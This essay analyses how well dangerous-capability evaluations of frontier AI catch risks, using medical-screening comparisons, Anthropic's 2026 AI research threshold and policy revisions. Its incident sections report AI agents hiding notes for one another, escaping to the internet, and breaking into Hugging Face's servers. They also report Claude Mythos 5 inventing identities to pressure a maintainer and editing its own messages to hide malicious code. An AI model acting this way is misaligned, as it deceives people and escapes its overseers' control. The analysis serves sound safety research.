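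Bova and colleagues identify two main causes of these failures. Evaluators don't know how capabilities will develop, so they can't be sure which tests to build next. Competition between AI companies can also use up the money and time needed for testing, or keep anyone from acting on a good estimate. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting investment between tests near the current frontier, which keep updating the estimate, and tests for more severe dangers, which limit the lag. In the example above, one reliable test at level 7 would reveal the crossing one step late instead of at least two.

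The single scale is the least realistic assumption, because a model can be excellent at software and poor at laboratory work. It is more reasonable within one field, such as AI research. In that field, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company's best task-based evaluations had saturated, meaning they were no longer hard enough. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) likewise found that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

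### The AI research threshold in 2026

Without useful task-based tests, Anthropic had to judge mostly from the pace of progress whether its AI research threshold had been met. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. The one at issue was a doubling of the pace, which the policy, as quoted by Zinner, defines as two years of baseline progress in one year.

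Anthropic's baseline is demanding because it compares the current pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, whether observed or expected.

On August 14, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, based on leading indicators, which are measures that should move before finished models improve. It was fairly confident that AI hadn't caused the original speed-up in 2025, but thought its models had become a key factor in sustaining it.

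The private version was less reassuring. Anthropic's central estimate in it was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

METR had access to that version and other internal data from August 12 to October 29. It also interviewed staff but didn't test the unreleased models itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by that date. It calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than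 "less than two". Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed the threshold by July.

No one can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, tracked Anthropic's models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

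From this and other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR also cautioned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that are easy to grade. An unusually slow period before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the speed-up.

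An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show either that progress had doubled or that it hadn't, so the verdict depends on which of the two Anthropic had to prove. Its policy doesn't specify. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on METR's public findings. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the project and didn't see the redacted evidence.

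Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, including forecasts of how future models would score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was missing too. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, since the threshold exists because AI research might become too fast to control. But the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

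Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, it added that this had already happened to it, and that it might be about to meet the threshold.

On November 10 Anthropic declared the threshold met based on progress it expected, not on anything it had observed in current models. Zinner notes that the company also removed a sentence saying it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

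Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that later that month Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This threshold is about how much a company uses its models for its own research, which pausing releases doesn't by itself limit.

### Waiting for the measurement or acting on a forecast

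The case for acting on forecasts is that a change of pace takes a long time to show up in scores. Suppose, with invented figures, that an index of capability rises by 1 point a month and each model's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If progress doubles to 2 points a month, a new model will be 6 points above the old trend after six months. That is two standard deviations, which is about when an evaluator could start to be confident that the pace has changed. By then the developer will have made as much progress in six months as it previously made in a year.

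Waiting for public releases adds to the delay. Mowshowitz thinks that, from released models alone, one could have argued that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change look more likely. An evaluator with inside access can avoid this part of the delay by dating each model from when employees began using it.

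METR had already recommended in May that Anthropic report more leading indicators, and the 2026 figures somewhat support that recommendation. The indicator that implied an acceleration of 1.97 used data up to July, while Mowshowitz recalls that Anthropic's published estimate in late September was "at least" 1.5. But the two figures may not measure the same thing, so the comparison is only suggestive.

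Employee productivity is another early marker, but developers have to convert it into a pace of progress before comparing it with a threshold. Cotra explains why doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output. Progress comes partly from training compute and partly from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, research speed rises with the square root of labour, so making research 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

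Cotra raises this to about 10 times because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. In informal polls in October, which Anthropic's staff answered by adding emoji on the messaging service Slack, they reported an average speed-up of about 12 times. That is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The conversion may be more useful as a warning against reading too much into surveys, because by the same arithmetic, if algorithms account for half of progress, staff who became twice as productive would speed up overall progress by only about 20%.

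Pretraining loss is a more precise early marker. Before a model learns to follow instructions or solve problems, it trains on a huge amount of text by predicting each next token. Its loss on new text is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 25% chance would have a loss of 1.39, and one that gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity, a related measure, is e raised to the power of the loss, which is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second. It can be read as the number of equally likely options for the next token.

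A developer can measure loss during pretraining, months before it has a finished model to test for dangerous capabilities. Loss also doesn't saturate the way exam scores do, because a model can nearly always predict text a little better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5, a kind of data that AI companies rarely share.

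Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he finds that basing a limit on it has drawbacks that a complete system for pacing AI development would have to make up for.

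Loss doesn't reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ greatly in ability, and a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI used its own code, so for a common limit to mean the same thing at every company, they would all need to measure loss on a shared sample and keep that sample out of their training data.

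No one knows at what loss a model becomes able to help build a weapon or automate research. Anthropic had the same problem with its sixfold buffer, which it expressed in effective compute but couldn't tie to dangerous capabilities. A faster fall in loss therefore doesn't show how fast dangerous capabilities are growing, but it is a good reason to test sooner. Doctors similarly use a child's age to decide when a screening is due, even though age doesn't indicate what the result will be.

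Forecasts have weaknesses that measurements don't. Outsiders can't check them when they are made, particularly if the evidence is secret, and a developer could choose whichever forecast suited it. Forecasters also guess both too low and too high. Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A developer that planned its tests around that forecast would have tested too seldom. If a forecast that turns out too high sets off an alarm, restrictions would begin early, and people might take the next alarm less seriously.

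These weaknesses matter less if developers use forecasts only to add caution. A worrying forecast could be enough to bring the next test forward, start work on safeguards or lower a cutoff, since a false alarm would usually mean some lost time and inconvenience. A reassuring forecast shouldn't be enough to postpone a test or remove a safeguard, because if it's wrong, developers could miss a dangerous model. Doctors treat parents' concerns the same way. They screen a child early if a parent is worried, but they still do the 18-month screen if the parent is confident that nothing is wrong.

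Developers would also need measures to track between tests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, so they could follow these measures directly. The developer would have to decide in advance how large a change in the measures should trigger a new test. In the earlier example, a company that tests every six months because an ability doubles every four months should start testing every three months as soon as its best estimate of the doubling time falls to two months, without waiting for proof that the faster pace will last.

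## Checking evaluations against what later happened

To find out how often evaluations were wrong, someone has to return to the models they flagged or cleared and see what those models turned out to be capable of. Testing more often doesn't provide this information. Medical researchers check screening tests this way by following patients for years, and the tests can perform much worse than the original studies suggested.

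### A screen that missed most cases

*Accuracy of Autism Screening in a Large Pediatric Network* (Guthrie, Wallis and colleagues, 2019) reported on 25,999 toddlers who had checkups at the clinics of a Philadelphia children's hospital. The clinics had screened 91% of them with an earlier version of the M-CHAT-R/F, the autism checklist for parents. The researchers then searched the medical records of all the children, including those who had passed, up to the ages of 4 to 8.

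The researchers had later records for 20,375 children, of whom 454 had an autism diagnosis by age 8 (Schenkman, 2019, *Standard screen misses majority of toddlers with autism*). The checklist had flagged only 38.8% of those 454 children, catching about 176 and missing about 278. Only 14.6% of all the children it flagged turned out to have autism, so it had also raised roughly 1,000 false alarms.

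Parikh and Ozonoff (2023), in *Brief Report*, cite a far higher pooled sensitivity of 83% for the checklist across earlier studies. But many of those studies followed only the children who screened positive, which left no way to count the children the checklist missed.

The Philadelphia clinics also didn't use the checklist as its designers intended. Nearly 60% of the toddlers who scored high enough to need a follow-up interview never had one, which probably explains many of the false alarms. Only half of the children were screened twice, and in that group the checklist caught about half of the autism cases. *Failure points in the early autism identification pathway* describes another large health system where staff routinely skipped the interview. An AI evaluation could lose accuracy in the same way if a developer validated it carefully and then skipped steps under pressure to release a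 model.

Some of the missed children may have shown no signs when they took the screen. *Autism screening at 18 months of age* reports that the checklist's predecessor looked promising when researchers compared its results with diagnoses made around the same time. Six years later, they found that it had caught only 38% of the children with autism.

As in Philadelphia, sensitivity was low in two other large cohorts listed in *Early Prediction of Autistic Spectrum Disorder Using Developmental Surveillance Data* (33% and 31%). But sensitivity varies between populations. *Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers in a Neonatal High-Risk Population* found a sensitivity of 62% among children with serious medical risks from birth.

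Even a screen this weak can be useful. The children it caught received their diagnoses 7.5 months earlier, on average, than the children it missed, and 72% of those who screened positive had some kind of developmental problem. Guthrie told Schenkman that nobody should take the results as advice to stop screening.

### When researchers check only the alarms

Verification bias arises when researchers check mostly positive results against the reference standard. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if a man's PSA is above a cutoff such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. AI developers create the same gap when they study flagged models in depth but stop reviewing models that score below every cutoff.

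The hypothetical evaluation from earlier sections, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, shows how large the distortion can be. At a base rate of 20%, it flags 340 of 1,000 models and clears 660. Suppose researchers later establish the truth about every flagged model but only a random tenth of the cleared ones.

| Result | Models | Checked | Found dangerous | Found harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
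| Positive | 340 | 340 | 180 | 160 |
| Negative | 660 | 66 | 2 | 64 |

If the researchers counted only the models they checked, they would overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity, because the checked group contains all the alarms and only a tenth of the clearances. They would calculate a sensitivity of 180/182, or 98.9%, and a specificity of 64/224, or 28.6%, and wrongly conclude that the evaluation misses almost nothing and raises false alarms about most harmless models.

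The statisticians Begg and Greenes proposed a simple correction. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, it uses the proportions among the checked subjects to estimate the numbers among the unchecked ones. In the example, 2 of the 66 checked negatives were dangerous, so the estimate for all 660 is

missed models = 660 × 2/66 = 20

correct clearances = 660 × 64/66 = 640.

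Sensitivity is then 180/(180 + 20), or 90%, and specificity is 640/(640 + 160), or 80%, which are the true values.

The correction works only if the checked negatives are typical of all the negatives. If the researchers had picked the 66 cleared models that worried them most, they would have found more misses and overestimated the total. The correction is also unreliable when there are few misses to find. Each of the 20 missed models had a one in ten chance of being in the sample, so the researchers had about a one in eight chance of finding none and calculating a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Even with two misses in the sample, a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from roughly 72% to 99%.

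In *Infant and dyadic assessment in early community-based screening for autism spectrum disorder*, for example, researchers randomly chose 1,100 of the 4,735 children who had passed a French-developed screen for infants and managed to follow up 579. One had autism, so they estimated that the screen had missed eight cases among all 4,735. By the usual exact calculation, one case in 579 is compatible with anything from one to about 45 missed cases. The estimate also assumes that the 516 children the researchers lost track of were no more likely to have autism than those they followed up.

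Health services can sometimes check negative results more cheaply by searching registers and clinic records, but many don't check at all. Of the 32 studies of newborn hearing tests in *Prevalence of permanent childhood hearing loss*, 21 reported no later follow-up, and only ten followed babies who had passed.

### When safeguards prevent the evidence

It is hard to check from later events whether flagged models were dangerous, because a developer that trusts an evaluation will add safeguards to the models it flags. If the safeguards work, a dangerous model causes no harm, and neither does a model flagged by mistake. Doctors have a similar problem when they give preventive treatment to everyone with a positive tuberculosis skin test. Few of those patients fall ill, so counting later illness would make most of the positive results look wrong.

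Suppose, with more invented figures, that a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing a visible incident in a year without safeguards and a 0.5% chance with them. The hypothetical evaluation flags 180 dangerous models, which get safeguards and cause 0.9 incidents on average. It misses 20 dangerous models, which cause 2 on average. The incident rate is then about 0.26% among all flagged models and 0.30% among all cleared ones. Because these rates are so close, the evaluation would look useless even though it works quite well.

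Verification bias makes sensitivity look too high, while successful safeguards make it look too low. The two distortions don't reliably cancel out, and a developer that keeps only a list of incidents can't tell how large either one is.

Developers can check whether a flagged model has the dangerous capability instead of whether it causes harm. This is better than withholding safeguards from some flagged models at random, which would solve the statistical problem but would be indefensible for a serious danger. Developers can test the model with its safeguards off in a sealed environment and study the requests that the safeguards blocked. A blocked request shows only that someone tried to misuse the model, so investigators would still have to check whether the model could have done what the person asked.

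OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test without the company's usual production safeguards. OpenAI believes, based on retrospective testing, that those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the production version of ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If that is right, the same models could have served the public for months without revealing what they could do. The figures deserve some caution because OpenAI built the retrospective test after the incident, when it already knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

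### What the record shows about four models

Evidence from outside formal evaluations now bears on at least four models, though it doesn't give a clean verdict on any of them.

| Model | Earlier finding | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Below the threshold for automated AI research | No public reports that it had automated a key field of research |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High in cybersecurity, below Critical | Played a smaller part in the Hugging Face break-in |
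| OpenAI's "Internal Model 1" | Still running a cyber evaluation | Drove the break-in |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Strong results from a predecessor in simulated attacks | Tried to plant malicious code in a real project during a test |

#### Claude Opus 4.6

METR accepted Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4.6 partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in a key field. The lack of reports is stronger evidence if people would have been likely to hear about the capability. A company whose model had automated a field of research would have reasons to publicise it, and its rivals would probably notice. If there were an 80% chance (an invented figure) that the public would have heard by then about a model with this capability, the lack of reports would divide the odds that the model has it by about five.

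The same absence of incidents would be much weaker evidence that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon. Even if it could, the chance of a visible attack within a few months might be 1%, so a few months without one would barely change the odds that the model has this capability. A clean deployment record therefore supports some negative evaluation results far better than others.

#### The Hugging Face break-in

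The trouble began in May 2026, when OpenAI was training several research models. On May 12 an agent left a note for other agents in a shared store for software packages. Two weeks later an agent found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who responded to an outage in July didn't know how significant it was. They rebuilt the store, and OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations.

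By July 8 the agents had restored their message board and their internet access. They were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. On July 11 and 12, agents looking for answers used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, then collected credentials for its databases and cloud accounts.

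OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, not Critical, because the model had been unable to attack hardened targets from start to finish without human help. In the main test for ruling out Critical, Sol found promising flaws in widely used software but never built a complete working attack. It was weakest at judging which flaws were worth pursuing.

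Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 21, OpenAI (2026) attributed it to a combination of models that included Sol and a more capable unreleased one, so Sol at first looked like a clear false negative. In August, OpenAI specified that the unreleased model, Internal Model 1, drove the main break-in, while agents running Sol reproduced an exploit and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

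Reproducing an exploit falls well short of the Critical threshold, so Sol's part in the incident seems compatible with its rating. OpenAI kept that rating afterwards, and *GPT-5.6* (2026), published on August 6, also placed an updated version of Sol at High. Internal Model 1 came much closer to the Critical description of carrying out a new kind of attack from only a broad goal, though it is debatable whether Hugging Face counted as a hardened target. That model was still under test, so the incident didn't show a published clearance to be wrong.

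The incident does expose a weakness in how OpenAI tested Sol. In the main rule-out test, Sol had the target's source code, and its attack campaigns ran under supervision. At Hugging Face, agents attacked live systems without the source code and shared discoveries across separate runs. Internal Model 1, which was comparable in scale to Sol, did much more in that set-up than Sol's test results suggested. Rerunning Sol as a large group of cooperating agents, in a sealed copy of those systems, would show whether its rating was too low.

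The evaluation's scores wouldn't have revealed the agents' attacks on Hugging Face. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would accept, but they wrongly believed the grader also checked their method. They continued the attacks for days without improving their scores. Anyone who wants to check an evaluation later therefore needs the full logs.

OpenAI has since turned the incident into a test of whether a model will attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried to in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and its successor Astra never did. The test measures what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, and Astra still met the Critical capability threshold.

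#### Claude Mythos 5

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

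In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The volunteer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

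The earlier capability findings hold up reasonably well here. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks, though it tested a predecessor of Mythos 5. But AISI hadn't anticipated how far an agent would go against real people without being asked to deceive anyone. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

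The figure of 9 runs in 43 isn't a reliable rate. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused the accounts it had left behind. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible without going out of bounds, and AISI can't be sure when the agents understood that their targets were real. AISI is now searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which is a way to check earlier negative results.

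Neither incident involved a malicious user, so they provide little evidence about thresholds for weapons, which mostly concern people who misuse a model. A case of misuse would be harder to interpret. Investigators would have to identify the model, which took days at Hugging Face even with the developer's help, and then work out whether the attacker could have succeeded without it. If the attacker could have, the case wouldn't show that an earlier alarm was correct or that clearing the model was a mistake.

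### Predictions that OpenAI checked after release

OpenAI has shown that a developer can predict a model's behaviour before release and check the predictions against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply from each and had a new model write a replacement. An automated grader counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. After release, the same grader counted the same behaviours in the new model's real conversations.

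For GPT-5.4, the researchers froze their predictions before looking at the real data, though their method included an improvement they had made after the model's release. Across several models, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed substantially, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

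On average, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same. The researchers predicted that the model would misuse a browser tool as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Without the recorded prediction, they might never have looked for the source of the error. They traced most of it to fixable differences between the simulation and the real product.

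A developer can easily lose this kind of check by changing its method. OpenAI published predictions for GPT-5.5 but then changed its simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare those predictions with the real rates. A validation study has to keep running the original method alongside any improved one.

These predictions concern common misbehaviour, not dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Ordinary conversations seldom contain a serious attempt to build a weapon, so they wouldn't show whether a model could help build one.

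### A study that developers could run

In a validation study for dangerous capabilities, developers would start by recording predictions before release and filing them with an outside body. For each model, the developer would state the probability that it has the capability, what evidence would later settle the question, and when someone will check. METR (2026) did part of this for GPT-5.6 Sol when it wrote on June 26 that it didn't believe Sol could fully automate AI research.

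METR based its judgement on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend because its own measurement was too uncertain. After discarding the attempts in which Sol had cheated, it estimated that the model could handle tasks that would take a person 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. A probability would have made METR's judgement easier to score, because a forecaster who gave a 5% chance to something that happened was more wrong than one who gave it 40%.

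The developer would then follow up every model at fixed times, both those it had flagged and those it had cleared. There are so few frontier models that it would have little reason to follow up only a sample of the cleared ones. It would search usage logs, collect incident reports and run new tests. CSIS recommends that government agencies require recurring evaluations, incident reports and audit logs from the developers whose systems they buy. These would supply much of the material for follow-up.

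Developers have an advantage over doctors when they retest, because a stored model doesn't change the way a child does between a screen at 18 months and a retest at age 8. Any ability that a retest reveals was therefore already present when the model was first tested. The testers shouldn't know the original result, since they might try harder with a model they expect to be dangerous.

Better tools complicate this, because new scaffolding may supply skills that the model itself lacked. The study should therefore report both what testers could have elicited from each model with the tools available at release and what they can elicit now. The later result matters more for models still in use.

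A retest can show that an earlier negative result was wrong, but it can't confirm that one was right, because it too gives only the lower bound on capability that Barnett and Thiergart describe. Some misses will remain hidden even after the best retest, so the study's estimate of sensitivity will probably be too high.

Storing dangerous models also creates a risk of theft. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted Internal Model 1 after the break-in and barred its researchers from using it. A study would need controlled exceptions to rules like that, and the information might not be worth the risk for the most dangerous models.

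Developers would have to pool their results, because no single company releases enough models. They would first need a shared definition of each capability. The outside body should also report each company's results separately, because an evaluation might be less accurate for some companies' models than for others. Similarly, the autism checklist in Philadelphia raised false alarms more often for girls and for children from poorer families.

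Open models would make a useful comparison. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so prevention hides less of what the model can do, and independent researchers can keep looking for missed capabilities. If an open model led to more incidents than a closed one with similar scores, that would be weak evidence that the alarms were right and the closed model's safeguards were working. It would be weak because attackers may choose open models for their lack of safeguards. Also, nobody has complete usage logs for open models, so many incidents would go unrecorded.

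### What 20 models can show

Suppose the pooled study covers 20 models, of which 4 turn out to be dangerous. The table shows possible results with exact 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, if the evaluation catches every dangerous model | 4 of 4 | 100% | 40% to 100% |
| Sensitivity, if it misses one | 3 of 4 | 75% | 19% to 99% |
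| Specificity | 13 of 16 | 81% | 54% to 96% |
| Correct alarms, if it catches all 4 | 4 of 7 | 57% | 18% to 90% |

An evaluation that misses more than half of dangerous models could therefore still have a perfect record on the few tested so far. Medical studies of rare groups have the same problem. In *Autism screening and diagnosis in children with congenital heart disease*, a checklist caught 4 of 6 children with autism, and the reported interval for its sensitivity was 33% to 100%.

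The real uncertainty would be greater, because the models aren't independent. If the 20 models came from four families of five, and the evaluation tended to make the same mistake throughout a family, they might provide only as much information as about seven independent models. At a base rate of 2%, there is a 67% chance that none of the 20 would be dangerous, and then the study couldn't estimate sensitivity. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about 10 percentage points, researchers would need around 35 dangerous models, which would mean evaluating about 175 models at a base rate of 20%.

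The outside body could learn more by asking developers for many smaller predictions about each model. A developer might predict whether a model will solve a particular laboratory problem within a year, or how much its score on a cyber test will rise with better elicitation. Twenty predictions for each of 20 models would give 400 results. These would be far from independent, but they could show whether a developer's forecasts are usually too low. They wouldn't show how well success on the smaller tasks predicts the dangerous capability itself.

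A developer can also learn from a single miss, without waiting for enough cases to calculate the evaluation's sensitivity. If a retest finds a capability that the original evaluation missed, the developer can look for the cause in the old logs. It may find that the budget was too small, that the model refused to answer, or that nobody tested several agents working together. It can then retest other cleared models for the same problem.

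## Revising a threshold that is already in use

When a developer finds that an evaluation has missed a capability or raised too many false alarms, it can change the cutoff score, the test, the definition of the capability threshold, or the action it takes once a model crosses the threshold. Each change needs different evidence. But a new version of a framework often makes several of these changes at once, and a reader told only that "the threshold changed" can't tell whether the developer fixed a faulty test or loosened its own requirements.

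| What changes | Evidence that would justify it | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff score | Scores from models whose real capability the developer has established in some better way | Newborn blood tests |
| Test | Results from both tests on the same models, showing that the new one makes fewer errors | The revised autism checklist |
| Definition of the threshold | Signs that serious harm begins at a different level of ability, or by a different route | Fasting glucose in diabetes |
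| Action | Signs that the safeguards prevent little harm, or do more harm than they prevent | Neuroblastoma screening in Japan |

### What doctors changed, and on what evidence

In 1997, an expert committee lowered the fasting blood glucose at which American doctors diagnose diabetes from 140 mg/dl to 126. This was partly a change of definition, because diabetes is defined by glucose, and no biopsy can show whether someone with a reading of 130 really has it. The committee therefore needed evidence from outside the definition, and it used damage to the retina, a typical complication. In three populations, retinal damage was rare across most of the glucose range, but its prevalence rose steeply at the highest readings. The old cutoff also missed most of the undiagnosed cases identified by the other accepted test, which measures glucose two hours after a sugary drink. Only about a quarter of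 those people had a fasting reading of 140 or more.

By one estimate, the new cutoff of 126 mg/dL increased the number of Americans classified as having diabetes by about 1.7 million, or 14%. Retinal damage also proved to be a less clear basis for the cutoff than it had seemed. A 2008 study of three other populations found no clear glucose level at which the damage began, and the cutoff identified fewer than 40% of the people who had it.

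For a weapons threshold, the nearest equivalent to the retinal evidence is a laboratory uplift trial. If several trials showed that novices begin to succeed at a particular level of model ability, a developer could move its threshold to that level and cite the trials as well as its own judgement. So far there have been too few trials, and too few successes in them, to show where that level is.

Newborn screening laboratories test a drop of dried blood for dozens of metabolic disorders, some so rare that a laboratory may wait years for a confirmed case. Until then, it must choose its cutoff for that disorder almost entirely from the scores of healthy babies. Laboratories around the world therefore began pooling their results. By the end of 2010, 130 sites in 45 countries had contributed, and the pooled data covered more than 10,000 confirmed cases and at least 25 million healthy newborns.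 The project used these data to set a target range for each cutoff, roughly between the most extreme healthy scores and the scores of affected babies. Only 42% of the 5,341 cutoffs in the database fell within their target range.

An AI developer is like a single small laboratory. Pooling scores would usefully show it how its cutoffs compare with other developers', but the companies have almost no confirmed cases to pool.

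In the mid-1980s, Japan began testing six-month-old babies nationwide for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer of nerve tissue that leaves traces in urine. The test found many tumours, and nearly all the children diagnosed survived. But many tumours in infants shrink without treatment, while the most dangerous ones tend to appear later. In a German study that screened about 1.5 million children, the death rate from neuroblastoma was 1.3 per 100,000 in the screened regions and 1.2 in the others. Some children had therefore had surgery or chemotherapy for tumours that would have done no harm, and Japan ended the programme in 2004. A later analysis of Japanese records did find fewer deaths among children born in the screening years, although better treatment might explain that.

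The neuroblastoma test was detecting real tumours, so a better cutoff alone wouldn't have solved the problem. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about one of its own thresholds in 2024. Its first policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. A year later, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't call for those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further testing. The company said it had picked the original trigger so that it would have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. That explanation is believable, but Anthropic was acting on a change of mind, without outcome data like Germany's count of deaths.

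Replacing a test is the least controversial kind of revision and the easiest to make unnoticed. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had swapped the autonomy tasks named in its policy for others that it thought better measured work that takes an expert two to eight hours. The policy was ambiguous about whether such a swap required a formal update. The new tasks may well have been better, but to show this, a developer would need to run both sets on several older models. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a low score came from a weaker model or a harder test.

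### How Anthropic's thresholds changed

Anthropic has revised its policy more often than it has publicly replaced its tests, and it records a reason for each revision. The table leaves out version 3.2, which changed only who oversees the company's risk reports.

| Version | Main change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Downgrades the self-copying threshold, adds one for AI research, and replaces tests chosen in advance with an argument that the model is far enough from each threshold | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold |
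| 2.1, March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold into automating entry-level research and dramatically speeding up progress; adds a weapons threshold for state programmes with moderate resources | To clarify which capabilities need more than ASL-3 safeguards |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse through a jailbreak is more likely |
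| 3.0, February 2026 | Separates what the company will do from what it recommends to the industry | Thresholds proved ambiguous, governments moved slowly, and one company can't provide the strictest safeguards alone |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Specifies that "doubling" means the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers had pointed out that the wording was unclear |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Novel weapons: a model must substitute for scarce experts, where before it had only to help significantly | To track the threat better |
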